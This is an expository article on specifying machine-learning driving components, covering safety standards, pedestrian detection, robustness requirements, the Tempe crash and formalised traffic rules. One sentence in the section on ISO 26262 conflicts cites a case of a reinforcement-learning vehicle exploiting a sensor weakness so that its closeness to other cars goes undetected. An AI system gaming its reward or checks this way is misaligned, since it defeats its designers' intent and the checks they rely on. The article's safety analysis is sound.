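# Why learned driving functions resist formal specification, and how their behaviour departs from what designers intend

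## What a specification does in car engineering, and what machine learning changes

An automated vehicle drives itself for some or all of a journey. Its software turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers write much of that software line by line, as they do for any other car, but they cannot do this for certain tasks. For example, nobody has written rules that pick out every pedestrian in every camera image, including those in rain, at dusk or half hidden behind a van. Engineers instead collect many example images and use a training procedure to produce the function. The resulting part of the driving software is called a machine learning (ML) component, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

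That fits poorly with a practice on which car safety has long depended. Before engineers build a safety-relevant part, they write a specification, which states explicitly what the part must do so that someone can check its behaviour. Most specifications are careful prose with numbers in it. A formal specification is written in mathematics or logic precise enough for a computer to decide whether a given behaviour meets it. "Stay at least two seconds behind the car in front" is easy to write in that form, unlike "drive considerately". A specification is meant to capture the intent, which is what the designers and the public want the vehicle to do, but much of the intent is never written down. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. A person who sets out with only that goal will fill in the missing details on the way, but the developers of an automated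 vehicle have to get those details into the machine somehow.

### From hazard to code and back

The main safety standard for vehicle electronics is ISO 26262, published by the International Organization for Standardization. It covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it work down from the whole vehicle to individual pieces of code, then test from the code back up to the vehicle. This process is called the V-model because it is usually drawn as a V.

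At the top left, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which they list the malfunctions that could hurt someone and judge how serious each risk is. For each hazard they set a safety goal and grade it with an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Every requirement they derive from the goal inherits its grade. For example, suppose the hazard is that a car brakes hard on a motorway for no reason. The safety goal is that the car must not do this. A software requirement might then be that the brake controller ignores any command for hard braking unless two independent signals agree. The software architects assign the comparison of the two signals to one unit, the unit's designer specifies its inputs, outputs and error handling, and a programmer writes perhaps twenty lines of code.

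The right arm of the V covers testing, starting with individual units and moving up. According to Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, unit tests check the code against the unit design, integration tests check the interactions specified in the architecture, and verification tests check the software against its safety requirements. This gives engineers traceability, which means they can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves and the hazard behind that requirement, or trace a hazard to its test.

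ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) lists methods for the software phases and recommends each to a degree that depends on the ASIL. Low code complexity has the highest recommendation at every level. Defensive programming, such as checking that a divisor is not zero before dividing, has it only at ASIL C and D. A team may substitute its own method if it gives a rationale. Importantly for automated driving, Part 6 covers malfunctions but not nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when it works as designed.

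### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A car that relies on cameras can hit someone even when its hardware and code have no faults. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers such cases. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or shortfalls in performance. The introduction explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and covers faults that make the system depart from it, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain without such faults. The introduction lists causes such as a failure to perceive the surroundings correctly, a lack of robustness to varying sensor input or weather, and unexpected decisions by the algorithm. ISO adds that these matter particularly for functions that use machine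 learning.

ISO 21448 distinguishes two sources of such hazards. A specification insufficiency (ISO writes "insufficiency of specification") means that the stated behaviour is incomplete or wrong. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the same standard, gives the examples of a driving function that does not keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front and a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because the specification has gaps. A performance insufficiency ("performance limitation" in the 2021 draft) means that the component fails to deliver the stated behaviour under some conditions. Either insufficiency causes harm only when a triggering condition, some feature of the traffic scene, exposes it.

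Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, analyse a hypothetical case in which an automated vehicle drives down a city street past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The vehicle has a functional insufficiency, since it cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. This stems from a specification insufficiency, since nobody specified that the road contains hidden areas where a pedestrian might be. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. To fix the problem, engineers first revise the specification. They add hidden areas to the vehicle's description of the world, extend the required skill from responding to road users to responding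 to hidden ones, and, if the vehicle uses learned components, require that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

The diagnosis would be different if the specification had covered hidden areas and the detector had missed a visible shoulder and arm because of low sun. That failure would be a performance insufficiency, which a better camera or more training images might fix. The distinction matters in practice to whoever writes the specification, because more training does not reliably produce a behaviour that nobody specified.

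### The parts of the driving software, and how they learn

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) divides a highly automated driving system into sensing, understanding, decision and action. Engineers commonly use a coarser division into perception, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the road, objects and people, planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and control operates the steering, brakes and engine. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), written at the Japanese parts supplier DENSO, places learned models in perception and planning and leaves control to conventional algorithms. An end-to-end model replaces most of these separately specified parts and maps sensor data to a path, or directly to steering and braking. In each case, designers also fix an operational design domain (ODD),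 the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is to drive itself.

Engineers train most perception models by supervised learning. They start with a model structure, in effect a very large formula whose parameters have no useful values yet. They supply examples that each pair an input x with a label y, such as a camera image and the outlines of the people in it. The training algorithm repeatedly runs the model on the examples, computes a loss that measures how far each output is from its label, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that minimize the average of L(f_θ(x), y) over all the examples. This expression refers only to labels, not to pedestrians. Engineers then measure the error on test data kept out of training. In its simplest form, imitation learning applies the same procedure to driving, with the sensor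 recordings as x and what a human driver did next as y, so that the model learns to reproduce the human's path or steering.

Reinforcement learning replaces labels with a reward function that engineers write. The model acts, usually in a simulator, and the function scores the consequences, for example by adding points for progress and deducting them for coming too close to another car. The algorithm makes actions more likely when high total reward followed them. Over many trials, this can produce skilful driving that no human demonstrated, but also behaviour that scores well and that nobody wanted. Loss and reward are both proxy objectives, measurable quantities that training optimises in place of what the designers intended.

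### A specification that is never complete

The V-model relies on each level fully stating what the level below must do. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, take this observation from earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues and apply it to learned components. A training set used in place of a specification does not meet this requirement because it contains only some of the inputs the component will encounter, which makes it "necessarily incomplete". The examples are not guaranteed to be representative, and even if they are, they may include too few dangerous cases, which tend to be rare. The model may also learn coincidental patterns that hold only in the examples.

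Training a model does not verify that it meets its requirement. Training makes the model correct by construction with respect to the training set, as far as the model and the algorithm allow, so a low training error shows that the procedure worked but not that the examples captured the requirement.

Salay and colleagues still see a role for specification. A high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can be complete, if abstract, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. Engineers can also write requirements for the data, check the data against them, and use coverage as a substitute for completeness, as software testers already do. The middle of the V is missing, the part that would state the right output for any given image. In perception it may be missing for good, since Salay and colleagues suspect that nobody can fully define "pedestrian" by rules. They suggest asking there for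 a partial specification, a set of conditions that correct behaviour must meet but that do not fully define it. For example, if a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, software can discard taller detections as false alarms.

Salay and colleagues found five areas where ISO 26262 conflicts with machine learning, including training sets and the definition of a hazard. The standard ties hazards to malfunction, but a driver who overestimates a capable assistance system and stops watching the road is in danger even when everything works. Salay and colleagues wanted the definition broadened to cover such interactions. They were less worried about the odd failures of reinforcement learning. In their example, a vehicle loses reward for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer detect when it is too close. An engineer can trace this behaviour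 to a fault in the reward function, and existing guidelines cover faults.

Salay and colleagues were also only mildly concerned about faults and failure modes. Learned components can have distinctive faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set, and finding them takes special tools, but the components fail in a familiar way, by giving a wrong output for some input. The fourth area is how much of the system a team hands to machine learning. An end-to-end model has no separate units that one team can specify and test alone. Any structure found inside it emerged in training and may change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues therefore advised that the standard allow machine learning only inside components, but this advice remains in dispute.

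The last area they examined is the list of required techniques. Part 6 of the 2011 edition contains 75 software techniques, of which 34 apply to single units. They assessed these 34 assuming that programmers still write the architecture and only the units are learned. Some carry over unchanged, mostly those that treat a unit as a black box, such as testing at boundary values. Fault injection also works, since a tester can break links in a neural network or change its weights at random. Others need adapting, such as walkthroughs, because reviewers cannot step through a neural network as they would through code. About 40%, or roughly 14 of the 34, do not apply at all. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained model.

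People often cite the 40% figure, but it is probably the least worrying of the five findings. It gives every technique equal weight, even though dropping a rule about variable names does a neural network no harm. Salay and colleagues proposed restating such rules by their purpose, so that the standard would require clarity without prescribing how to achieve it, but rewording of that kind cannot make up for a missing specification.

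Their analysis concerned the 2011 edition, but the rules have changed slowly since. ISO reviewed the 2018 edition of Part 6 in 2024 and kept it in force. The German standards body DIN, on its *Road vehicles* project page, dates the start of a revision to October 2024. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL expected a third edition in 2027 that would tailor Part 6 to machine learning. ISO has also issued a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Its abstract covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, and the evidence for a safety argument.

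### The semantic gap

When a training set replaces the specification, Mohseni and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, warn of a possible mismatch between "designer objectives" and "what the model actually learned". A model learns its target classes from training data, together with some mathematical constraints on its parameters, without a formal specification. Describing the danger this way helps separate two problems that the term "incomplete data" conflates. A data set can misrepresent the designers' intent, and a model can also learn the wrong thing from a data set that represents that intent quite well. Mohseni and colleagues suggest breaking learned components into smaller ones with smaller tasks, which is roughly the opposite of an end-to-end design.

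Burton and colleagues call the difference between the intended function and the specified function the semantic gap, and they trace it to three causes. The first is the complexity and unpredictability of the system's operating environment. A city street holds people and vehicles of many shapes, speeds and abilities, and it will change as new forms of transport arrive and people adapt to automated cars. The second is the complexity of the system itself, which must reconcile data from several kinds of sensor and predict what others will do. The third is the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. An ordinary car's specification can omit many situations because a driver will deal with them. Without a driver, the specification has to cover all of them, including those in which no completely safe option exists.

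Machine learning produces functions that nobody could write as rules, but Burton and colleagues argue that it turns the problem of writing the specification into the problem of showing that the learned behaviour meets the intent. They call this a paradox, or a "no free lunch" effect. In their example, a classifier gives an 83% probability of a pedestrian in part of one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a person and 67% of being a road sign. It is also hard to decipher how the classifier reached either result.

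Showing that a learned function behaves as intended seems to require a statement of the intent, but engineers used machine learning because they lacked one. People can usually still judge a single case without a general rule. For example, a person looking at a photograph can say whether there is a pedestrian in it. Engineers can therefore gather evidence case by case, but this evidence is statistical and holds only for cases like those they sampled.

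Burton and colleagues also list ways to narrow the gap. Developers can confine the vehicle to certain stretches of motorway or to well-mapped districts, which gives up part of the intended function. They can also restrict learned components to narrow tasks and back them with parallel sensing and plausibility checks, which adds parts and cost.

Nolte and colleagues argue that machine learning is less to blame for this than people often suppose. They quote the safety engineer Philip Koopman's line that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee" and reply that the open world causes much of the problem. Their example of a pedestrian between parked cars supports this, because a team that forgot hidden areas would have had the same accident with hand-written code. They do grant that some difficulties are specific to learned components, among them the labels and coverage of data sets, models too large for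 anyone to inspect, and outputs that jump after slight changes in input. A reviewer reading hand-written code may notice that no line deals with hidden areas, but can't find such a gap by reading a file of trained parameters.

They judge that current assurance practice does not yet connect safety requirements for the whole vehicle to tests of the learned component. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already analysed the vehicle's safety and written system-level requirements. It requires traceability from those requirements down to the learned component but gives no specific method. Researchers are still working out good safety measures for the whole vehicle, and turning those measures into pass-or-fail test criteria remains difficult however engineers build the system. DPS, Albania's standards body, lists a March 2026 proposal for one part of an ISO 8800 series. That part would set general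 requirements and leave the details for machine learning to later parts.

### From intent to the road

For a learned component, then, the left arm of the V becomes a longer chain, and each link after the first has only the previous link to work from. For the pedestrian between the parked cars it runs like this:

1. **Intent.** The car should not hit people who step out, and it should not crawl past every parked van either.
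2. **Written requirement.** The vehicle must respond to vulnerable road users, including hidden ones. The wish not to crawl has already gone missing.
3. **Numbers.** Someone decides at what distance the system must detect a person, and how often it may fail.
4. **Data.** Engineers collect images, and annotators decide whether an arm behind a bonnet counts as a pedestrian.
5. **Training objective.** A loss function sets how much a missed person costs relative to a false alarm.
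6. **Learned function.** Training settles on whatever patterns in the images reduce that loss, which may or may not be the ones a person would use.
7. **Behaviour on the road.** Planning acts on the output in streets that can differ from those in the data, a difference called distribution shift.

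## Stating what a perception component should recognise

A complete specification of "detect pedestrians" would give the right answer for every image the camera can produce. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) describes a camera whose images measure 1,280 by 960 pixels, so the specification would be a rule about the brightness and colour of some 1.2 million points. No one is close to writing such a rule. Most of the pixel values showing a woman change if she swaps a dark coat for a yellow one or steps towards the camera, but hardly any change if a life-size poster of her takes her place, even though only the poster changes the right answer.

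A definition in words does better at first. Suppose the requirement defines a pedestrian as a person on foot on or near the road. This leaves out a person in a wheelchair, so the author adds wheelchairs, then children on scooters, then a mechanic lying half under a van, and the list has no obvious end. A person pushing a bicycle fits the definition but may look like a cyclist, and may become one a moment later. Posters of people and reflections in shop windows raise a different problem. The definition already excludes them, but it contains nothing a computer could use to tell them from pedestrians in an image.

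Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try to define a pedestrian in formal logic. Under their definition, an object is a pedestrian if it is standing and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected. They offer this as a sufficient condition, meaning that whatever meets it is very likely a pedestrian, though a mannequin would meet it too. It is not a necessary condition, since it excludes someone who sits in a wheelchair, has lost an arm or has their head hidden behind another object. The definition also has what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem. A computer can apply it to pixels only if someone has also defined Leg, Arm, Torso and Head, and a leg is no easier to define over pixels than a pedestrian.

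### Whether the task is impossible to specify or only hard to finish

In 2012, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the parts supplier Bosch argued in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* that this is more than a drafting problem. Engineers turn a goal into a technical requirement using knowledge and assumptions that the paper calls a deductive model. For an airbag, the goal is to open in an accident, and the deductive model equates an accident with a certain acceleration. Object recognition has no such model in advance. Engineers know that each scene has a right classification, but they have only samples, perhaps thousands of hours of classified driving.

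Developers train a general-purpose function on samples, but they may choose the wrong kind of function. If they choose a straight line and the true relation is a sine wave, no parameters will make the function correct, however well it fits the samples. Reviews and unit tests can show that each neuron works as it should, but not that the vehicle meets its safety goal, because nobody has refined that goal into requirements that a test could check.

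Salay and Czarnecki add that a vehicle moving among people must perceive human categories, and they cite psychological evidence that rules capture such categories only partly and that examples must supply the rest. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* (Rouder and Ratcliff, 2006), their source, reviews experiments on whether people sort things by abstract rules or by comparison with stored examples. The data supported neither theory exclusively, because participants used rules when the stimuli were easy to confuse and examples when they were distinct.

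This only weakly supports the claim that nobody can specify what a pedestrian is, because how people sort things doesn't determine whether someone could write down a definition. Children may learn to recognise triangles from examples, for instance, but a triangle still has a complete definition.

In one sense, a complete formal definition could also exist. A trained network is a precise rule over pixels, and if one ever agreed with careful human judgement on every image, its parameters would define "pedestrian" completely. They would still fail as a specification by Salay and Czarnecki's standard, which requires that a person be able to understand the limits of what it covers. The argument therefore shows only that nobody knows how to write a complete definition that people can check, which makes the specification incomplete rather than impossible. Salay and Czarnecki in effect accept this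 weaker conclusion. Under their adapted version of ISO 26262, engineers would write the strongest partial specification they can, along with requirements for the data.

Car engineers have dealt with incomplete specifications before. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a 2009 German court case in which a pothole produced the same acceleration as a crash and set off an airbag. But engineers can analyse the airbag rule in advance and estimate how often potholes will trigger it wrongly. When they have only samples, they cannot judge beforehand how incomplete the specification is. Spanfelner and colleagues therefore propose that developers accept some residual risk, quantify it, and test until violations of the safety goal are improbable enough.

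### Conditions that every pedestrian meets

Salay and Czarnecki propose that before using machine learning, developers check whether an easier requirement that can be programmed would do. They argue that "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be completely specified, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can, using radar, lidar (a laser scanner) and conventional signal processing. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that avoids all obstacles avoids all pedestrians.

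"Obstacle" is harder to define than this suggests. Spanfelner and colleagues describe a radar system that may mistake drink cans and gully covers for cars and brake. The planner also needs to identify an obstacle, for example as a bollard or a child, to predict whether it will move. The simpler requirement is probably best used as a backstop behind a learned detector, where it rules out driving into a solid object merely because the detector could not classify it.

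When the requirement does have to mention pedestrians, engineers can write precise conditions without defining the word. Gauerhof and colleagues require that, 50 metres from a crossing, the system miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five and place each one within 50 centimetres of their true position. They don't define "pedestrian", but they require that the images show pedestrians "of a type that may use crossings on UK roads" and that someone label them all correctly. These conditions rule out late and badly placed detections, but whoever collects and labels the images still has to decide what counts as a pedestrian.

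A necessary condition restricts what a word such as "pedestrian" can refer to. For example, Salay and Czarnecki limit a pedestrian's height to eight feet instead of the earlier nine. This condition applies to any image, including those nobody has collected. It rules out lamp posts and lorries, but not shorter things such as bins, dogs and post boxes.

The limit also wrongly excludes some real people, such as a performer on stilts, a worker on a ladder or a student riding on a friend's shoulders. Nearly everyone else is within the limit, but the filter can still exclude them if the software gets their height wrong. A camera image does not contain heights in feet, so the software has to calculate them from an estimate of distance. If it overestimates the distance by 30%, someone who is six foot three comes out at just over eight feet and is filtered out.

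If the software uses the condition to delete detections, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more people. Salay and Czarnecki also describe a more cautious use. When the learned detector has low confidence, a simple programmed rule treats any object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. The car will then sometimes slow down for a bin. The rule still misses the man on stilts, but it covers other pedestrians even when the detector is unsure.

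Conditions can also draw on context. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a pedestrian must be within some distance of the road and cannot be in a shop window, where the figure may be a mannequin. These conditions would exclude many posters and reflections. They would also exclude a person behind the glass of a bus shelter, who may be about to step into the road, if the software misclassified the glass as a shop window. Applying the shop-window condition requires the software to recognise shop windows, which raises the grounding problem again.

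### Requirements relative to human sight

Salay and Czarnecki also propose invariants, which require the output to stay the same under certain changes to the input. For example, the component should still detect a pedestrian after snow is added to the picture. But enough snow would hide the pedestrian from anyone, so the requirement needs a limit. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base this limit on human judgement in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. If a change to an image does not affect human judgement, it should not affect the component's output.

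To apply this to frost, blur and brightness alike, they need a common measure of how much an image has changed. They build it from two existing measures of image quality. VSNR is infinite when the change is invisible to people. VIF is 1 when the changed image x′ is as good as the original x, lower when it is worse and higher when it is better. The visual change is then

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1, and otherwise 1 − VIF(x, x′).

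Zero means no visible harm, and values near 1 mean that little of the original information remains.

To find the limits, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online, showed them pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and asked whether each showed a car. Some pictures had been changed in one of eight ways: colour shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, compression or random noise. For each kind of change, five people judged each of 1,000 changed images and their originals, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point where human performance dropped significantly. For frost, accuracy held up to a Δv of 0.84, and answers stayed consistent with those for the originals up to 0.91.

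These limits go into two requirements:

- **Correctness-preservation.** The component's accuracy on images changed by no more than the human limit must be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation.** Within the corresponding limit, the component must keep its original answers at least as often as it does for barely changed images. This needs no labels, since it compares the component only with itself.

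Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. On the larger of the two image collections, the shortfalls were small. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point at most, and several models slightly beat the target for prediction-preservation (keeping answers steady) on average. The test is also very strict. It passes a model only if the estimated loss plus a margin for sampling error is zero or less, so a model with no measured loss would fail. The gaps were more serious on the collection of small, low-resolution pictures, where one model lost eight percentage points of accuracy under contrast changes. Another came second of seven for accuracy under compression but last for prediction-preservation, so the two requirements detect different faults.

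The method gives someone specifying a pedestrian detector a measured limit instead of an arbitrary one, and it rules out a detector that degrades in conditions people cope with. But both requirements compare the component with its own performance on clear images. A detector that misses half of all wheelchair users in sunshine meets the accuracy requirement if it misses the same half in frost. The requirements also use averages, so better performance on adults can hide worse performance on children. The published limits apply to cars in whole photographs, not to finding pedestrians in a street, and Hu and colleagues say that the limits do not carry over to a different distribution of images. A team would have to repeat the experiment with its own kind of road scene.

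### Formal properties of meaning and of stability

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed in 2018 the properties that researchers had written down for neural networks. They consider a formal specification of a perception task that mimics human perception "very hard, if not impossible" to write. They still found many properties that people can state, and the ones that bear most on a pedestrian detector are these:

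| Kind of property | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | A wrong answer for any image within a small pixel distance of a labelled example | All images farther from the examples |
| Global robustness | Different answers for two nearly identical images | Whether the shared answer is right |
| Semantic invariance | An answer that changes when an object moves or changes size in the picture | Whether the unchanged answer is right |
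| Semantic robustness | Different answers for two similar scenes | Which scenes count as similar, and the right answer for them |
| Input-output relation | An output that breaks a stated condition, such as a height limit | Whatever the condition does not mention |
| Distributional assumption | Guarantees for inputs unlike those in training | How the detector behaves on such inputs |
| System-level property | A moving vehicle that comes too close to an object | What the detector should have reported |

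A useless detector that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image shows the difference between meaning and stability. It has perfect global robustness, which requires that f(x₁) ≈ f(x₂) whenever x₁ and x₂ differ by less than some bound β, because its output never changes. It also satisfies semantic invariance, semantic robustness, and a fairness property that requires equal detection rates for different groups of people, since its detection rate is zero for every group.

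A perception component can fail local robustness around a picture of a pedestrian only because a person has labelled that picture. The label supplies the meaning, and the property extends it only to a tiny neighbourhood of almost identical images. Proofs of such robustness, which a later section covers, therefore show little about whether the component will recognise a new pedestrian in a new street.

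The semantic properties are more useful than this test suggests, because they concern changes to the scene itself. Seshia and colleagues describe a scene s by its contents, such as pedestrians, vehicles and road features, and treat the image as a rendering R(s). Semantic robustness then requires that f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)) whenever s and s′ are similar scenes. Moving a pedestrian one metre to the left alters thousands of pixels but barely alters the scene. However, someone has to write the scene description and decide which scenes are similar. A person pushing a bicycle and a person riding one may be close in such a description, but a planner needs to treat them differently.

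Only two entries in the table say anything about the right answer without borrowing it from a label. An input-output relation does so when its condition has real content, as the height limit does. A system-level property does so by leaving the detector out. For an automatic braking system, Seshia and colleagues write

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ],

which means that at all times, if the automated vehicle is moving, its distance from any object around it exceeds Δ. The formula does not contain the word "pedestrian". In a simulator a computer can check it exactly, since the simulator holds the true position of every object. On the road the vehicle knows those positions only through its own perception. Seshia and colleagues can derive from such a formula which inputs deserve a search for failures, but they describe the result as guidance and not as a specification for the network.

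### Letting failures extend the specification

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) makes that search part of writing the requirement. It starts from a standard relation in requirements engineering, D, S ⊨ R, which means that a system S satisfies requirements R under domain assumptions D. Its example is an automated braking system whose learned detector must always detect pedestrians. A program generates scenes by combining pedestrian size, clothing, crossing direction and weather, and runs them in a driving simulator. The vehicle failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, people crossing from left to right, or bad weather.

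Engineers can respond to a failure by changing the system, for example with new training data, by making the requirement more exact, or by stating an assumption they had left unspoken. Bennaceur and colleagues treat extreme fog as a case for stating an assumption, since the vehicle perhaps should not be driving itself in it. Each such exclusion needs scrutiny, because a team can make any detector pass by shrinking the operational design domain far enough. It is reasonable to exclude fog from the domain, for example, but not children.

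The method turns a vague requirement into a growing list of explicit cases, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that the list is ever complete. The generator varies only what engineers have put into it, so a person pushing a bicycle appears only if an engineer has thought of bicycles. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, think this limit is inherent, because anything physically possible can happen on a road. Their examples of conditions that designers could overlook include a pedestrian on a motorway.

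### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo test vehicle under the control of Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out how the software classified her:

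| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

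The sensors worked well enough for the software to detect an object more than five seconds before the crash and track it until impact. But each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, which left it no movement to extrapolate. It also assigned typical goals to certain classes, so it predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road the whole time, but the software did not predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

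By then it was too late to steer around her. To guard against false alarms, the software was designed to suppress hard braking for one second when it first calculated that a collision was imminent, and it did so here. *Bus & Motorcoach News*, citing the NTSB's findings, reported that the operator, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking down towards where she had placed her phone.

The unsteady labels look like a learned error, which ISO 21448 calls a performance insufficiency. The rest came from design choices. Engineers had decided that a new label would cancel the path history, that "other" objects would have no goal, and that the software would delay hard braking. The design also had a specification insufficiency because it "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB (quoted in *Fortune*, 2019). Gauerhof and colleagues knowingly make the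 same omission to keep their example simple, assuming that pedestrians cross only at the crossing.

Better recognition would have solved only part of the problem. If the software had kept a single label for Herzberg, it would have preserved her path history, but if that label had been "other", it would still have assigned her no goal. If it had classed her as a pedestrian throughout, it could have extrapolated from her walking speed, but it still would not have predicted that she meant to cross, because she was away from a crosswalk. Testing against a requirement for stable output, of the kind that Hu and colleagues or Seshia and colleagues describe, might have exposed the changing labels, but it would not have revealed that the designers had made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

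*Fortune* reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence about cases nobody has listed, because it is the company's own account of how new software handles a case it already knew. More training images of people pushing bicycles might have made the labels in Tempe more consistent, but they would not have changed the rule that discarded her path history.

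## Stating how an automated vehicle should drive

Planning should be easier to specify than perception. Every country has laws about how to drive, and courts have spent decades deciding what those laws mean in particular cases, whereas no legislature has defined what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Driving laws are also mostly about speeds, distances and lane positions, which a computer can use in calculations.

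### One rule, from statute to formula

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic law, requires drivers to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, by Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, points out that the Convention does not clearly define how large this distance is. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues think this vagueness suits courts, which often have to judge an accident on thin evidence. An automated vehicle records its surroundings, so they see no reason not to hold it to an exact rule.

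They get from German law to a formula in four steps. First they collect the relevant statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice. Then they rewrite each rule in precise prose that a lawyer can check. For following distance, the prose says that the car must be able to avoid a collision even if the vehicles ahead suddenly stop. Next they pick out the basic conditions in that prose, such as two vehicles sharing a lane, and define each one by measured positions and speeds. Finally they join the conditions into a formula of metric temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times. It uses the ordinary signs ∧ (and), ¬ (not) and ⇒ (if the left side holds, so must the right), together with operators for time:

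- **G φ** means that φ holds at every moment from now on.
- **F φ** means that φ holds at some later moment.
- **O φ** means that φ held at least once before.
- **P φ** means that φ held at the previous moment.

An interval after an operator limits its reach, so O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the last three seconds". Slightly simplified, the rule for following distance is

G ( same_lane ∧ other_in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in) ⇒ safe_distance ).

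The inner bracket is true only at the moment a cut-in begins, when the other vehicle is cutting in but was not a moment before. The whole formula requires the car to always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in less than three seconds ago, a limit the researchers chose. Without this exception, a car would break the rule whenever someone pulled in front of it.

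"Safe_distance" still needs a definition. If the car drives at speed v, can brake at rate b and reacts after time t, and the lead vehicle drives at v_lead and can brake at b_lead, the required distance is

d = v²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead) + v·t.

The first two terms are the braking distances of the two vehicles, and the last is the distance the car travels before it reacts. Maierhofer and colleagues set b to 10 m/s², b_lead to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. With both vehicles at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is about 11 metres. A driver who keeps two seconds behind the car in front would leave 60 metres at that speed. Eleven metres is enough only if the car reacts almost at once and brakes about as hard as good tyres on a dry road allow.

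Maierhofer and colleagues present nine rules for German motorways in this form. Two of the team later extended the work to junctions with a new colleague. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, add five rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority and left turns. In both papers the researchers had to supply numbers for ideas that the law leaves open:

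| Legal idea | Value chosen |
|---|---|
| Braking abruptly on an open road | Slowing at more than 2 m/s² |
| Impeding the traffic flow | Driving at least 54 km/h below the allowed or suggested speed |
| Congestion | Three or more vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster than traffic to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Stopping at a stop sign | Standing still for three seconds |
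| Making another driver brake at a junction | The other car slows by 1 m/s² or more within 15 metres |

These values are plausible, but another team could defend quite different ones. The junction rules also leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police officers' signals, and they assume a clear view. They therefore do not cover the earlier example of a pedestrian hidden between parked vehicles.

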